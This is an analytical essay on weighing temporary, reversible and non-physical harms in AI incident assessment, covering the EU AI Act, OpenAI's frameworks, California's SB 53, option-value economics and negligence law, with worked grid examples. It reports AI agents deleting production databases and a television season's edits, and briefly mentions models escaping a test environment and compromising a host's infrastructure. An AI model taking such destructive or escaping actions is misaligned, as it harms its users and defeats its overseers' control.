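# How temporary, reversible and non-physical disruptions should count in AI harm assessments

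## What temporary, reversible and non-physical mean, with three cases

AI harm assessment means judging how much damage an AI system has done, or could do, to people, property or institutions. Regulators do it when they decide which events a company must report, AI developers when they decide which of a model's abilities call for extra safeguards, and researchers when they score how badly a system behaved in a test. Few assessors dispute that death, injury and destroyed equipment count. Assessors disagree far more about how much harm to record when an AI system causes a disruption that ends, such as a power cut that engineers repair by the evening or the loss of a database that is later restored from a backup.

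The question comes up often with agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running commands or changing records, with little supervision. On 24 April 2026 an agent took nine seconds to delete the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. The company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that renters arrived the next morning to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. More than thirty hours after the deletion, the hosting company, Railway, still could not tell him whether recovery was possible, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old copy of the database.

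The data was later recovered, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway had kept separate disaster backups off-site. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. An assessor who inspected the database today would find nothing missing, even though the deletion disrupted the rental firms' business that Saturday.

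People who work on such cases weigh harm in roughly four ways. Some reserve special weight for harm that nobody can undo. Others put harm to bodies and equipment first. A third group wants to measure every loss on one scale, usually money, and a fourth treats small disruptions mainly as warnings of larger ones. Much of the disagreement is hard to follow because people tend to use "temporary", "reversible" and "non-physical" together, as if they meant the same thing.

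### Duration, restoration and physical damage

A disruption is temporary if it ends, either on its own or through repair. A change is reversible if someone can restore the system's earlier state, whether or not anyone does, though restoring it does not undo what people suffered in the meantime. A disruption is non-physical if it deprives people of a service, data or an orderly market without damaging bodies or equipment. These terms all differ from loss of function, which means only that a system no longer does its job, whether or not anything is broken.

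Each property can occur without the other two. Suppose a voltage surge ruins a laboratory's frozen tissue samples, and the laboratory reopens the next day. The disruption was temporary, but the loss is physical and irreversible. Or suppose a storm flattens a rural power line that the owner could rebuild but never does. That damage is reversible, but it is physical and lasting. A reported case involved a loss that was non-physical but neither temporary nor reversible. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped the data for a finished television season, destroying months of work, and the show cannot air.

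Reversibility depends on the surroundings as much as on the action. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a severity scale for agents, defines an action as reversible if the environment offers an operation that restores the prior state. Writing a draft that the user can discard is reversible under this definition, but deleting data from a store with no version history is not. The PocketOS deletion is harder to classify. Railway held deletions made through its dashboard for 48 hours so that customers could cancel them, but the agent used the programming interface, which ran the same command immediately. Read literally, the definition makes the agent's action irreversible. The off-site backups made it reversible, though nobody at PocketOS knew that for more than a day.

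Duration also needs care because a fault and the harm it causes can end at different times. On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country after instability spread through 17 of its 22 en route control centres. The halt lasted a little over four hours, but *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026) reported that disruption continued into the weekend. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights after the halt, though the FAA cautions that the halt did not directly cause all of them (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). Nobody has shown that AI caused this failure (the FAA's early findings concern a router installation), but if it had, the length of the halt would still understate how long passengers' losses lasted.

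*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) sorts harms into eleven categories and rates each separately for duration and irreversibility. Damage to physical infrastructure ranks second for irreversibility but is rated short to medium in duration, while reputational harm ranks only fifth but is rated medium to long. Khan and Prithula also find that one property can matter under a moral theory when the other hardly does. On a rights-based view, a long denial of a right is worse than a brief one, but it matters little whether someone later repairs the violation. The ratings are Khan and Prithula's own judgements, not measurements, so they are better evidence that duration and irreversibility can diverge than of how often they do.

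### The parts of total harm

With the properties apart, the total harm of a disruption comes to a short sum:

total harm = (loss per hour × duration) + cost of restoration + residual loss

The product in brackets is the interim loss, which is what people go without while the system is down. The cost of restoration covers repair crews, replacement parts and staff time. Residual loss is what is still lost after service or data has been restored, such as records that no backup held or the life of a patient who died while the power was off. An event can therefore be fully reversible for the system and still leave people with a residual loss.

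Loss per hour is rarely constant. Power usually returns to some districts before others, so an assessor has to add up the hours group by group. The usual unit is the customer-hour, one customer without service for one hour. Suppose 500,000 customers lose power, and half get it back after three hours and the rest after nine. The first three hours add 1.5 million customer-hours, and the next six, with 250,000 customers still without power, add another 1.5 million, for a total of 3 million. Multiplying all 500,000 customers by nine hours would give 4.5 million and overstate the loss by half.

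The harm a disruption does per hour can matter more than how long it lasts. In February 2026 Reuters relayed a *Financial Times* report of a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud division the previous December, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon instead blamed misconfigured access controls, and said that the interruption had affected only a tool for viewing costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. If Amazon's account of the effects is right, the interruption did almost no harm despite its length. By contrast, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026) describes an interruption of Anthropic's Claude models that was over within an hour but drew more than 2,000 outage reports. Such reports are a poor measure of loss, but it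 would be odd to rank the two events by their length.

Restoring lost data does not give people back the time they spent coping with its loss. Crane spent the Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He also expected weeks of work to reconcile the billing records with the old copy of the database. The recovery presumably spared him much of that reconciliation, but he and his customers had already spent the time rebuilding bookings.

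Environmental law has dealt with the same problem for decades. Under the US rules for oil spills, in eCFR's *Natural Resource Damage Assessments* (1996), making the public whole requires both returning the damaged resources to their earlier condition and compensating for the interim losses. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2004/35/EC* (2004), on environmental liability, has a similar rule, under which the compensation owed grows with the time that recovery takes. Authorities need not class damage to a habitat as significant if the habitat will recover within a short time and without help, but a proven effect on human health always counts as significant. A wetland differs from a billing system, but the directive combines two treatments of temporary harm that AI assessors tend to present as rivals. It lets authorities disregard damage that heals quickly by itself, and it requires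 compensation for other damage based on how long it lasts.

### Where people make these judgements

Whether a disruption is temporary, reversible or non-physical matters in practice mostly at thresholds, the levels of harm or capability at which a rule or safeguard begins to apply. Incident-reporting laws contain several. The EU's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", which includes disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is serious and irreversible, while California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, serious injuries and property losses. An older US definition, in a 2016 presidential directive, is wider. Hanson explains that the directive counts an event as a significant cyber incident if the event jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of systems and is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public confidence.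 An event can meet that definition with no physical damage and no attacker.

Companies use threat models to help set the thresholds in their safety frameworks. A threat model is a structured account of how a capability or behaviour could lead to harm. It treats the likelihood of the harm separately from its severity, which is how bad the harm would be. If a developer's threat model for attacks on a power grid counts only destroyed equipment, an agent that could black out a city for a day without breaking anything may never reach the threshold.

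Public databases of AI incidents involve the same decision on a smaller scale. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, sorts news events partly with AI-generated text. Its entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), classes the deletion as an AI incident, on the ground that it harmed property and communities, and lists "significant data loss". The entry is dated 27 April, the day Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. That description is still accurate for the interim loss, but the residual loss turned out to be much smaller than people feared.

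Researchers who test agents usually build the judgement into a score. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, the grader scores each case from 0 to 100, considering reversibility, the scope of the impact and the components affected. The researchers keep a case for their collection if it reaches 50 points, the mark for partly harmful behaviour. The grading instructions attach no fixed weight to reversibility, so two careful graders could give the same deleted file quite different scores. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) takes a narrower approach and sorts agents' actions into five classes by how far someone can recover from them. The paper also warns against reading the classes as a measure of severity, since an action that someone can recover from later "can still cause serious harm" first.

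How severe a disruption was and how much of it to attribute to AI are separate questions. In November 2026, several large US banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages within days of each other. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to botched patches, which technical staff were rushing out because AI models now find software flaws so quickly. The NSA cited routine maintenance. Bank customers lost access for the same number of hours whichever account is right.

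### Three constructed cases

Real incidents vary in too many ways to show what difference the choice of principle makes, so the three cases below share a cause. In each, an AI agent with maintenance rights at an electricity distributor, the company that runs the local power lines, makes an error, and no attacker is involved. All figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates from real events.

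In OUTAGE, the agent cuts off 500,000 customers for 9 hours, but no equipment breaks. The loss is 4.5 million customer-hours, or $45 million at an assumed $10 per customer-hour.

In RECORDS, the power stays on, but the agent silently corrupts the records of 500,000 customers, and the errors remain for three weeks. Staff rebuild most of the records at an assumed cost of $3 million, but they cannot recover 10,000 of them (2%).

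In TRANSFORMER, the agent destroys one large transformer. Engineers reroute the supply, which limits the outage to 5,000 customers for 9 hours. That is 45,000 customer-hours, or $450,000. A replacement costs an assumed $8 million and takes two years to arrive.

| All figures assumed | OUTAGE | RECORDS | TRANSFORMER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers affected | 500,000 | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Customer-hours without power | 4.5 million | 0 | 45,000 |
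| Interim loss at $10 per customer-hour | $45 million | no price set | $450,000 |
| Cost of restoration | no price set | $3 million | $8 million |
| Residual loss | no price set | 10,000 records | no price set |
| Time until the earlier state returns | 9 hours | 3 weeks; never for 10,000 records | 2 years |
| Physical damage | none | none | one transformer |
| Total of the priced items | $45 million | $3 million | $8.45 million |

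OUTAGE is temporary, reversible and non-physical. RECORDS is non-physical and mostly reversible, though a small part of the loss is permanent. TRANSFORMER is physical but reversible, since a new transformer restores the earlier state. Customers get their power back the same day, long before the transformer is replaced.

The totals in the bottom row depend heavily on the assumed prices. At $10 per customer-hour, OUTAGE costs more than five times as much as TRANSFORMER, but at about $1.80 the two would cost the same. RECORDS looks cheapest mainly because nobody has put a price on three weeks of wrong data. Three weeks are 504 hours, so 500,000 corrupted records make 252 million record-hours. At about 17 cents per record-hour, RECORDS would cost as much as OUTAGE, even without counting the 10,000 records that are never recovered. The totals also leave out any deaths or injuries while the power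 is off, and the risk of a second fault during the two years in which the distributor has one transformer fewer.

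## The view that irreversible harm deserves special weight

In the totals for OUTAGE, RECORDS and TRANSFORMER, a dollar that customers lose for nine hours counts the same as a dollar lost permanently. Some assessors think this is a mistake. They hold that an irreversible harm is worse than an equally costly reversible one, and that an assessment should show the difference.

The best reason for this view is that people who use AI agents are still learning how those agents fail. After a reversible failure, they can find the cause, restore the earlier state, tighten the agent's permissions and try again. They may learn just as much from an irreversible failure, but they cannot get back what they lost. Nobody who uses a new technology can avoid every error, so it makes sense to care a great deal about whether people can recover from their errors.

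Khan and Prithula also argue that irreversibility makes a harm more severe because it removes the possibility of repair or compensation. A distributor can refund a customer it has overcharged, but it cannot compensate a customer whose death it caused.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists worked out the argument about learning in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wild area that its owner could develop now or later. Development is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how much the wild land will be worth to people in future, though this will become clearer with time. An owner who waits can use that later knowledge to decide whether to develop. Arrow and Fisher showed that preservation therefore has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value, and which a calculation using only today's best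 estimates leaves out. This holds even for an owner who has no dislike of risk and cares only about the average outcome.

The OECD also credits the idea to Henry, who published in the same year. It says waiting has this extra value for the owner only if there is uncertainty, the action is irreversible, and people have a chance to learn more.

The argument can overturn an ordinary calculation. Suppose an irreversible action gains 10 and has a 50% chance of causing a loss of 16 later. Acting now yields 10 − 0.5 × 16 = 2 on average, so it looks worth doing. But if the decision-maker could wait a month without giving anything up and learn whether the action would cause the loss, she would act only if it would not. Waiting would then yield 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, so it is better than acting now, even though acting now has a positive expected result.

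AI agents often act within seconds, leaving no time to wait, so for them it is more useful to ask what people can undo afterwards. For example, an action might bring a gain of 10 now, which people keep whatever happens, and a 50% chance of losing 30 later.

| What people can do about the loss | Calculation | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 − 0.5 × 30 | −5 |
| Undo the action for 2, before any loss falls | 10 − 0.5 × 2 | 9 |
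| Undo the action for 2, after they have already lost 12 | 10 − 0.5 × (12 + 2) | 3 |

The gain, the possible loss and the odds are the same in every row, but the action is a good bet only if people can undo it early enough. Being able to undo it adds 14 to the expected result if people do so before losing anything, and 8 if they have already lost 12. If they have lost 18, the expected result is zero. If they have lost 28, undoing the action saves them nothing, and the expected result is −5, the same as if nobody could undo it.

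This supports giving irreversible harm extra weight, but not ignoring reversible harm. The 12 that people lose before they undo the action counts in full, and it lowers the expected result from 9 to 3. An assessor who ignored reversible losses would rate the two situations as equally good.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher's argument assumes information arrives with time, whether or not anyone goes ahead with the development. People learn much of what they know about AI agents' failures by using agents, so waiting may teach them little. This weakens the case for delay but probably strengthens the case for reversibility, because a small trial that operators can undo is then one of the few safe ways to learn.

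Precautions can also be irreversible. The OECD notes that investments and policy costs may be as hard to reverse as environmental damage, and mentions fishing fleets as the usual example. A distributor that dismantles an automated control system for fear of what an agent might do with it may not be able to restore it. The argument therefore favours whichever course leaves more options open, which may not be the more cautious one.

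A harder problem is that Arrow and Fisher's argument concerns decisions, whereas many severity scores describe events that are over. If an assessor scores TRANSFORMER afterwards and includes a price for the distributor's two years of reduced spare capacity, adding a premium for irreversibility would count the same loss twice. The premium makes more sense when a developer is setting a threshold in advance. It may also make sense for lasting losses that nobody can price yet. For example, the 10,000 missing records in RECORDS might be worthless, or they might be needed to settle a billing dispute in five years.

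### The EU's test for critical infrastructure

The EU has written a strict version of this view into law. Under the AI Act, an event is a serious incident if an AI system directly or indirectly causes one of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
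- serious harm to property or the environment

Only the disruption of infrastructure has to be irreversible. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Act leaves many terms in this definition vague or undefined, and many companies have complained that they do not know what to report.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* tries to settle what the terms mean. A disruption of infrastructure can be serious if it might lead to an imminent threat to life or physical safety, if it destroys key infrastructure, or if it disrupts social and economic activities. Almost any power cut across a large city would disrupt those, so seriousness by itself rules out rather little. Irreversibility does most of the work. The Commission gives five signs of it:

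- Someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure, or the event destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available.
- The event contaminates water, soil or air.
- Essential records, such as patient data, civil registries or financial transactions, are missing or corrupt, and nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct them.
- A critical point in a network, such as a rail junction or a power substation, is permanently out of action, and repair or replacement would take years.
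- A satellite is lost, and replacing it would typically take years.

Several of these signs describe damage that is reversible but slow to repair. A utility can eventually replace a substation, and communities can often clean up contaminated soil. The Commission's broader reading fits the option-value argument fairly well, since what mattered in the example was how much people lost before they could undo the action, and a loss that lasts for years can be close to a permanent one. But it also makes the boundary harder to find, and the Commission does not say how to classify damage that takes six weeks or six months to repair.

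The European Commission lists "temporary system downtime" among its examples of ordinary incidents and malfunctions. The Act requires these to be reported only if they lead to one of the four serious results.

The shortest reporting deadline can easily pass before anyone knows whether damage is permanent. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended law, which normally gives the provider, the company that supplies the AI system, 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. In the PocketOS case, three days passed between the deletion and the news of the recovery. PocketOS is not critical infrastructure, but if the same thing had happened to a hospital's patient records, the provider would have had to decide while the data still seemed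 to be gone.

The European Commission wants a provider in that position to send an initial report, which the Act allows to be incomplete. For the first two days, a provider therefore has to report a disruption that may turn out to be irreversible, as well as one that certainly is. This seems a sensible use of the learning argument, because an unnecessary report takes an afternoon or so of somebody's time, whereas the authorities could lose their chance to act if a report is missing.

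### Whether the guidance is final and when the duty begins

No final version of the guidance seems to have come out by early December 2026. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to its notice, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). When the Commission later proposed the set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, it described the guidance as still under preparation. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists the guidance as a draft on a page that takes the finished Omnibus into account, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

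The duty also does not yet apply to most of the systems the guidance covers. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which the Act identifies by their use or by the product they belong to, and the Commission originally expected it to start in August 2026. The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The official text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, does not give the article on incident reporting a separate new date. But only providers of high-risk systems have to report under that article, and Latvijas Banka takes the duty to begin on the same two dates. The Omnibus did not change the definition of a serious incident.

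Even after those dates, the infrastructure test may seldom apply to the AI systems that run infrastructure. Where providers already have equivalent duties under other EU laws, such as the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, the AI Act requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission interprets this exemption as covering AI in electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure. In its example of what a provider would still have to report, an AI system that decides which areas lose power during a shortage uses a proxy for household income and so keeps cutting off poorer districts. Those power cuts could all be short and damage nothing, but they would still count because of who lost power, regardless of whether the harm was reversible.

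Developers of the most capable general-purpose models follow separate rules and report to the EU's AI Office. They too must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI has already informed the AI Office of one incident, in which its models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

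### OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI closely tracks the capability behind it and prepares safeguards. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", which means that nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", which means that people either feel the severe harms immediately or cannot avoid them because no feasible remedy exists.

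The "or" in OpenAI's criterion makes it much looser than the EU's test. A sudden blackout meets the criterion even if engineers repair everything within days, and so does a slow harm that nobody can fix. The criterion excludes only harm that is both slow and fixable, such as billing errors that build up over months and that staff can correct from paper copies. OpenAI therefore gives irreversibility some special weight without requiring it. The company seems to have had irreversibility in mind when it began tracking AI self-improvement as a separate category, since it described a hard-to-follow acceleration in AI capabilities as a "potentially irremediable" risk.

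The size requirement is much harder to meet in this framework. For OpenAI, harm is severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. At the $10 per customer-hour assumed for OUTAGE, $200 billion equals 20 billion customer-hours, or 100 million customers without power for more than eight days. A blackout on that scale could qualify even if it damaged no equipment. OUTAGE is more than 4,000 times too small to qualify, and would be even if its damage were permanent.

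OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, sets a far lower threshold for catastrophic risk. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damages or losses, in a single incident, whether or not the harm is sudden or repairable. If "losses" covers lost service, which the wording leaves open, a nine-hour power cut affecting about 11 million customers would meet the threshold. OpenAI uses this framework alongside the older one and accepts that the two may define catastrophic risk differently, so the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion still affects what the company chooses to track.

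### Grading reversibility instead of filtering by it

A rule can take account of reversibility without requiring that harm be irreversible, as EU environmental law does. The directive on environmental crime requires authorities judging whether damage is serious to consider the original condition of the environment and how long-lasting, extensive and reversible the damage is. Reversible damage may still be serious if it is extensive enough. The directive on environmental liability also counts reversible damage, since it requires compensation for interim losses.

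The European Commission borrows this approach for most of the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. For property, it considers whether the owner can restore what was damaged, along with the economic impact, the property's cultural or historical importance, the effect on people's livelihoods and the knock-on effects. For health, however, the Commission took its list from existing guidance on medical devices and does not require permanence. Temporary impairment of a body function or an illness that puts someone in hospital can be serious harm, even if the patient recovers completely.

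A provider may have to report an incident in which its AI system causes someone to lose the use of a hand for a month, but the infrastructure test does not require a report when an AI system cuts off a city's power for a day, provided the power comes back and nothing is broken. The Commission gives no reason for this odd difference, though there may be good reasons to treat bodies and power grids differently.

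The OECD's definitions show how disruptions of infrastructure could be graded. As the European Commission quotes them, any disruption of critical infrastructure by an AI system is an "AI incident", and a serious and irreversible disruption is a "serious AI incident". A reversible power cut would therefore still count as an AI incident. The AI Act uses nearly the same words for the upper level but does not require anyone to report incidents at the lower level.

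Khan and Prithula rank their eleven categories of harm by irreversibility. Environmental harm comes first. Financial or occupational harm comes last, because restitution, insurance or a new job can often make up for lost money. They place digital harm seventh, noting that backups may restore lost data but the effects of surveillance may persist. However, a ranking of whole categories is too coarse to sort single events. Bodily harm, for example, includes both death, the clearest case of irreversible harm, and minor injuries that heal. The category ranks third, behind damage to physical infrastructure.

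Their comparison of moral theories is more useful here. A utilitarian, who judges by the total of benefits and suffering, cares a lot about reversibility because a lasting harm keeps reducing the total. A pragmatist, who judges by practical results, cares about it for much the same reason as Arrow and Fisher, because irreversible harm leaves people with fewer options. Followers of John Rawls worry especially about permanent losses to the worst-off, which they think nothing can offset. A deontologist, who judges acts by moral duties, treats reversibility as secondary, and natural law theorists do not treat it as decisive.

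As Khan and Prithula describe these theories, none of them implies that reversible harm doesn't matter. The theories that give reversibility the least weight arguably imply that it does matter, because if a wrong is just as wrong after someone repairs the damage, the repair is no reason to leave the wrong out of the record.

### Large harms that the filter leaves out

The main objection to the EU's test is that it filters out reversible harm, however large. A premium would only make reversible harm count for less than irreversible harm of the same size. If OUTAGE affected a hundred times as many customers, fifty million people and businesses would lose power for nine hours, at a cost of $4.5 billion. If nothing broke, this would still not be an irreversible disruption, while the loss of one substation that takes several years to replace might be. The filter also ignores repetition. A provider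 whose agent caused OUTAGE every month would do $540 million of harm in a year without meeting the test once. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* makes the related criticism that the draft guidance looks at single failures of single systems and so misses effects that accumulate or cascade when AI systems interact.

Defenders of the test can reply that reporting has to be selective. The European Commission argues that without a focus on serious incidents, authorities would receive a flow of reports that call for no action. That is a fair worry, since officials who receive thousands of reports about brief interruptions may well overlook an important one. But the Commission is defending the word "serious", in a discussion of fundamental rights, and its argument does not show that harm must also be irreversible to be reported. A threshold of, say, a million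 customer-hours would also limit the number of reports, while still covering the largest power cuts.

A better reply from defenders is that the infrastructure test is only one part of the Act's definition, which also covers deaths and serious harm to health that an AI system causes indirectly. If a patient died because a ventilator stopped during a nine-hour power cut, the event could count as a serious incident because of the death, even though the power came back. This still leaves a gap for disruptions whose harm is large in total but spread thinly, such as lost wages, spoiled food and missed appointments across half a million households. Reports under other EU laws may fill some of that gap, though the people who receive them are not necessarily looking for patterns in AI failures.

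The learning argument also counts against the filter. Reversible mistakes deserve some leniency because people can learn from them without lasting harm, but they can learn only if somebody records what happened. The European Commission names early warning as the first purpose of the reporting duty, to help authorities notice harmful patterns. A rule that excludes every reversible disruption of infrastructure loses the warnings that come with the least harm. A graded rule could avoid this. It might give providers two days to report damage that is or may be irreversible, because authorities may need to act at once, and 15 days to report large disruptions that are already over.

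### Verdicts on the three cases

OUTAGE does not meet the definition in the draft guidance. It is probably serious, because it disrupts social and economic activities and affects 500,000 customers, but it ends within nine hours and nothing is broken. It would meet the definition only if someone died or suffered serious harm to their health.

TRANSFORMER may qualify, even though it leaves a hundredth as many people without power. The transformer is specialised equipment, and the two-year wait for a new one fits the Commission's signs of irreversibility. It is less clear whether the disruption is also serious, because engineers rerouted the supply and restored power the same day. A regulator would have to decide whether one transformer is "key infrastructure". The loss might also count as serious harm to property, in which case the provider would have 15 days to report it instead of two.

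In RECORDS, the records that staff rebuild do not count as irreversible harm. The 10,000 that they cannot recover are the only strictly irreversible loss in the three cases. These lost records match the Commission's sign about records if a regulator regards an electricity customer's data as essential. But the power stayed on throughout, so it is doubtful that the grid's operation suffered a serious disruption.

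All of this concerns the definition. If the agent counts as a high-risk system for managing the electricity supply, the exemption for infrastructure would probably apply. Its provider would then have to report any of the three cases under the AI Act only if it involved a breach of fundamental rights.

An assessor who uses a premium instead of a filter gets a different order. OUTAGE keeps its full $45 million, and TRANSFORMER starts at $8.45 million before the premium. To put TRANSFORMER first, the assessor would have to multiply the $8 million for the lost transformer by about 5.6. Leaving aside the three weeks of wrong data, RECORDS would match OUTAGE if each of the 10,000 lost records were worth $4,200, including the premium. That value is high for an old electricity bill, but it may not be for the only record that a household depends on medical equipment at home.

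## The view that physical harm should come first

An assessor could also rank TRANSFORMER above OUTAGE for the simpler reason that something broke in TRANSFORMER. On this view, death and injury come first, then damage to equipment and buildings, then loss of service, data or money, whether or not anyone can undo the loss. Courts have applied a version of this view to power cuts for decades, and California wrote parts of it into SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI.

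People who hold this view start from the premise that almost everything a person values depends on being alive and able to act. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room, and equipment lying on his arm is giving him very painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that many people are watching. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what Jones suffers. If he is right, small losses to many people do not outweigh a grave injury to one.

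The example supports ranking OUTAGE low only to the extent that nine hours without power are like missing a football match. It does not support ranking TRANSFORMER high, because a transformer cannot suffer. People who rank damaged equipment above lost service need a different argument, and they usually argue that there is better evidence for the damage. An inspector can photograph a burnt-out transformer, and its owner can produce the invoice for a new one. The $45 million figure for OUTAGE is based entirely on an assumed price.

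Financial losses also spread further than physical damage. A falling crane damages what it hits, but when a city's power fails, a bakery loses sales, its flour mill loses an order and the mill's driver loses a shift, while a bakery in the next town sells more bread. An assessor has no obvious place to stop counting, and each step makes it harder to say how much of the loss the AI system caused.

### Power cuts in the law of negligence

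Lawyers use the term "pure economic loss" when someone loses money without being injured or having her property damaged. In common-law countries, people who carelessly cause such a loss usually don't have to pay for it.

In *Spartan Steel v Martin*, a leading English case from 1972, contractors digging up a road broke the power cable to a steel factory, which had no electricity for more than fourteen hours. The owners had to remove the metal in the furnace before it solidified, which reduced its value by £368 and cost them £400 of profit on that batch. They also lost £1,767 of profit on four more batches they could have melted during the power cut. The Court of Appeal made the contractors pay for the damaged batch, including the lost profit on it, but not for the other four. The owners therefore bore about 70% of the loss, and would have borne all of it if the furnace had been empty.

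Lord Denning, one of the judges, reasoned that power cuts are a hazard everyone runs, and that most people put up with them and try to make up the lost work the next day. Each person's loss is usually small, so he thought it fairer for everyone to bear their own than for one contractor to bear them all. He also feared there would be no end of claims, many of them inflated or false and hard to check. Lord Justice Edmund Davies dissented because the contractors could foresee the loss of the later batches as easily as the damage to the first, and he saw no principle for treating the two differently.

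American judges share the worry about endless claims. In a 1931 case about careless accountants, Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The Supreme Court of California reasoned similarly in 2019, in a case about a gas leak near Los Angeles that lasted almost four months and drove thousands of residents from their homes. The court ruled that local businesses that had lost customers could not recover their losses, because it saw no workable way to separate them from everyone else who had lost trade.

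These decisions support the view less than they seem to. They settle who should pay for a loss, and a judge can refuse to make a contractor pay without thinking the loss was small. Denning never denied that the factory had lost £1,767. Severity scores and incident reports don't make anyone liable for an indeterminate amount, so most of his reasons don't apply to them, though his concern about inflated figures does. Legislatures also lift the rule when they think a loss is important enough. For example, the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 lets people claim profits they lost because of a spill even if the oil didn't touch their property.

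### Lost data under EU product law

The EU recently extended product liability to one kind of non-physical loss, the destruction or corruption of data. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for the harm that defective products do, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive also counts death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property. It covers products, including software and AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

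Under the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, a victim can claim the cost of recovering or restoring data. But destroyed data do not automatically amount to a material loss if she can get them back at no cost, for instance from a backup or by downloading them again. The same applies if a company restores data that were temporarily unavailable. Suppose a defective AI application deletes a family's photographs. If a specialist takes three weeks to recover them and charges €600, the family can claim the €600. If the provider restores them from its own backup after three weeks, the family may have nothing to claim, even though it went without the photographs for just as long.

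The directive excludes data that people use for professional purposes, even if they also use them privately. According to its recitals, this is to avoid too much litigation. The PocketOS database would fall outside the directive because it was a business's data, whether or not anyone had recovered it. Pure economic loss still creates no liability under the directive. The lawmakers accepted that lost data can be real damage, but used a limit much like Denning's to keep down the number of claims.

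### What SB 53 counts as property

SB 53 applies to companies that train the largest AI models. Most of their duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, sets out in full. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

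- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property", so a loss of property need not involve physical damage. Data probably qualify, because California's Civil Code has long treated intangible things, such as an author's composition and the goodwill of a business, as things people can own. In a related dispute in 2003, a California appeal court held that an insurance firm whose database had crashed could not claim on a policy covering "direct physical loss", because the lost data had no physical form. SB 53's definition does not contain the word "physical", so an agent that deleted a large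 company's customer records could well have caused a loss of property under it.

Lost service is harder to count as property damage. A customer whose power is off for nine hours still owns everything she owned before. The more natural reading is that a power cut counts only for what it ruins, such as food, stock and machinery. A lawyer might argue that the power cut also damaged her supply contract, which is intangible property, but then almost any financial loss would be a loss of property. OpenAI's governance framework uses similar words, so under the narrower reading its billion-dollar threshold would be much harder for a blackout to reach than the assumed $10 per customer-hour suggested.

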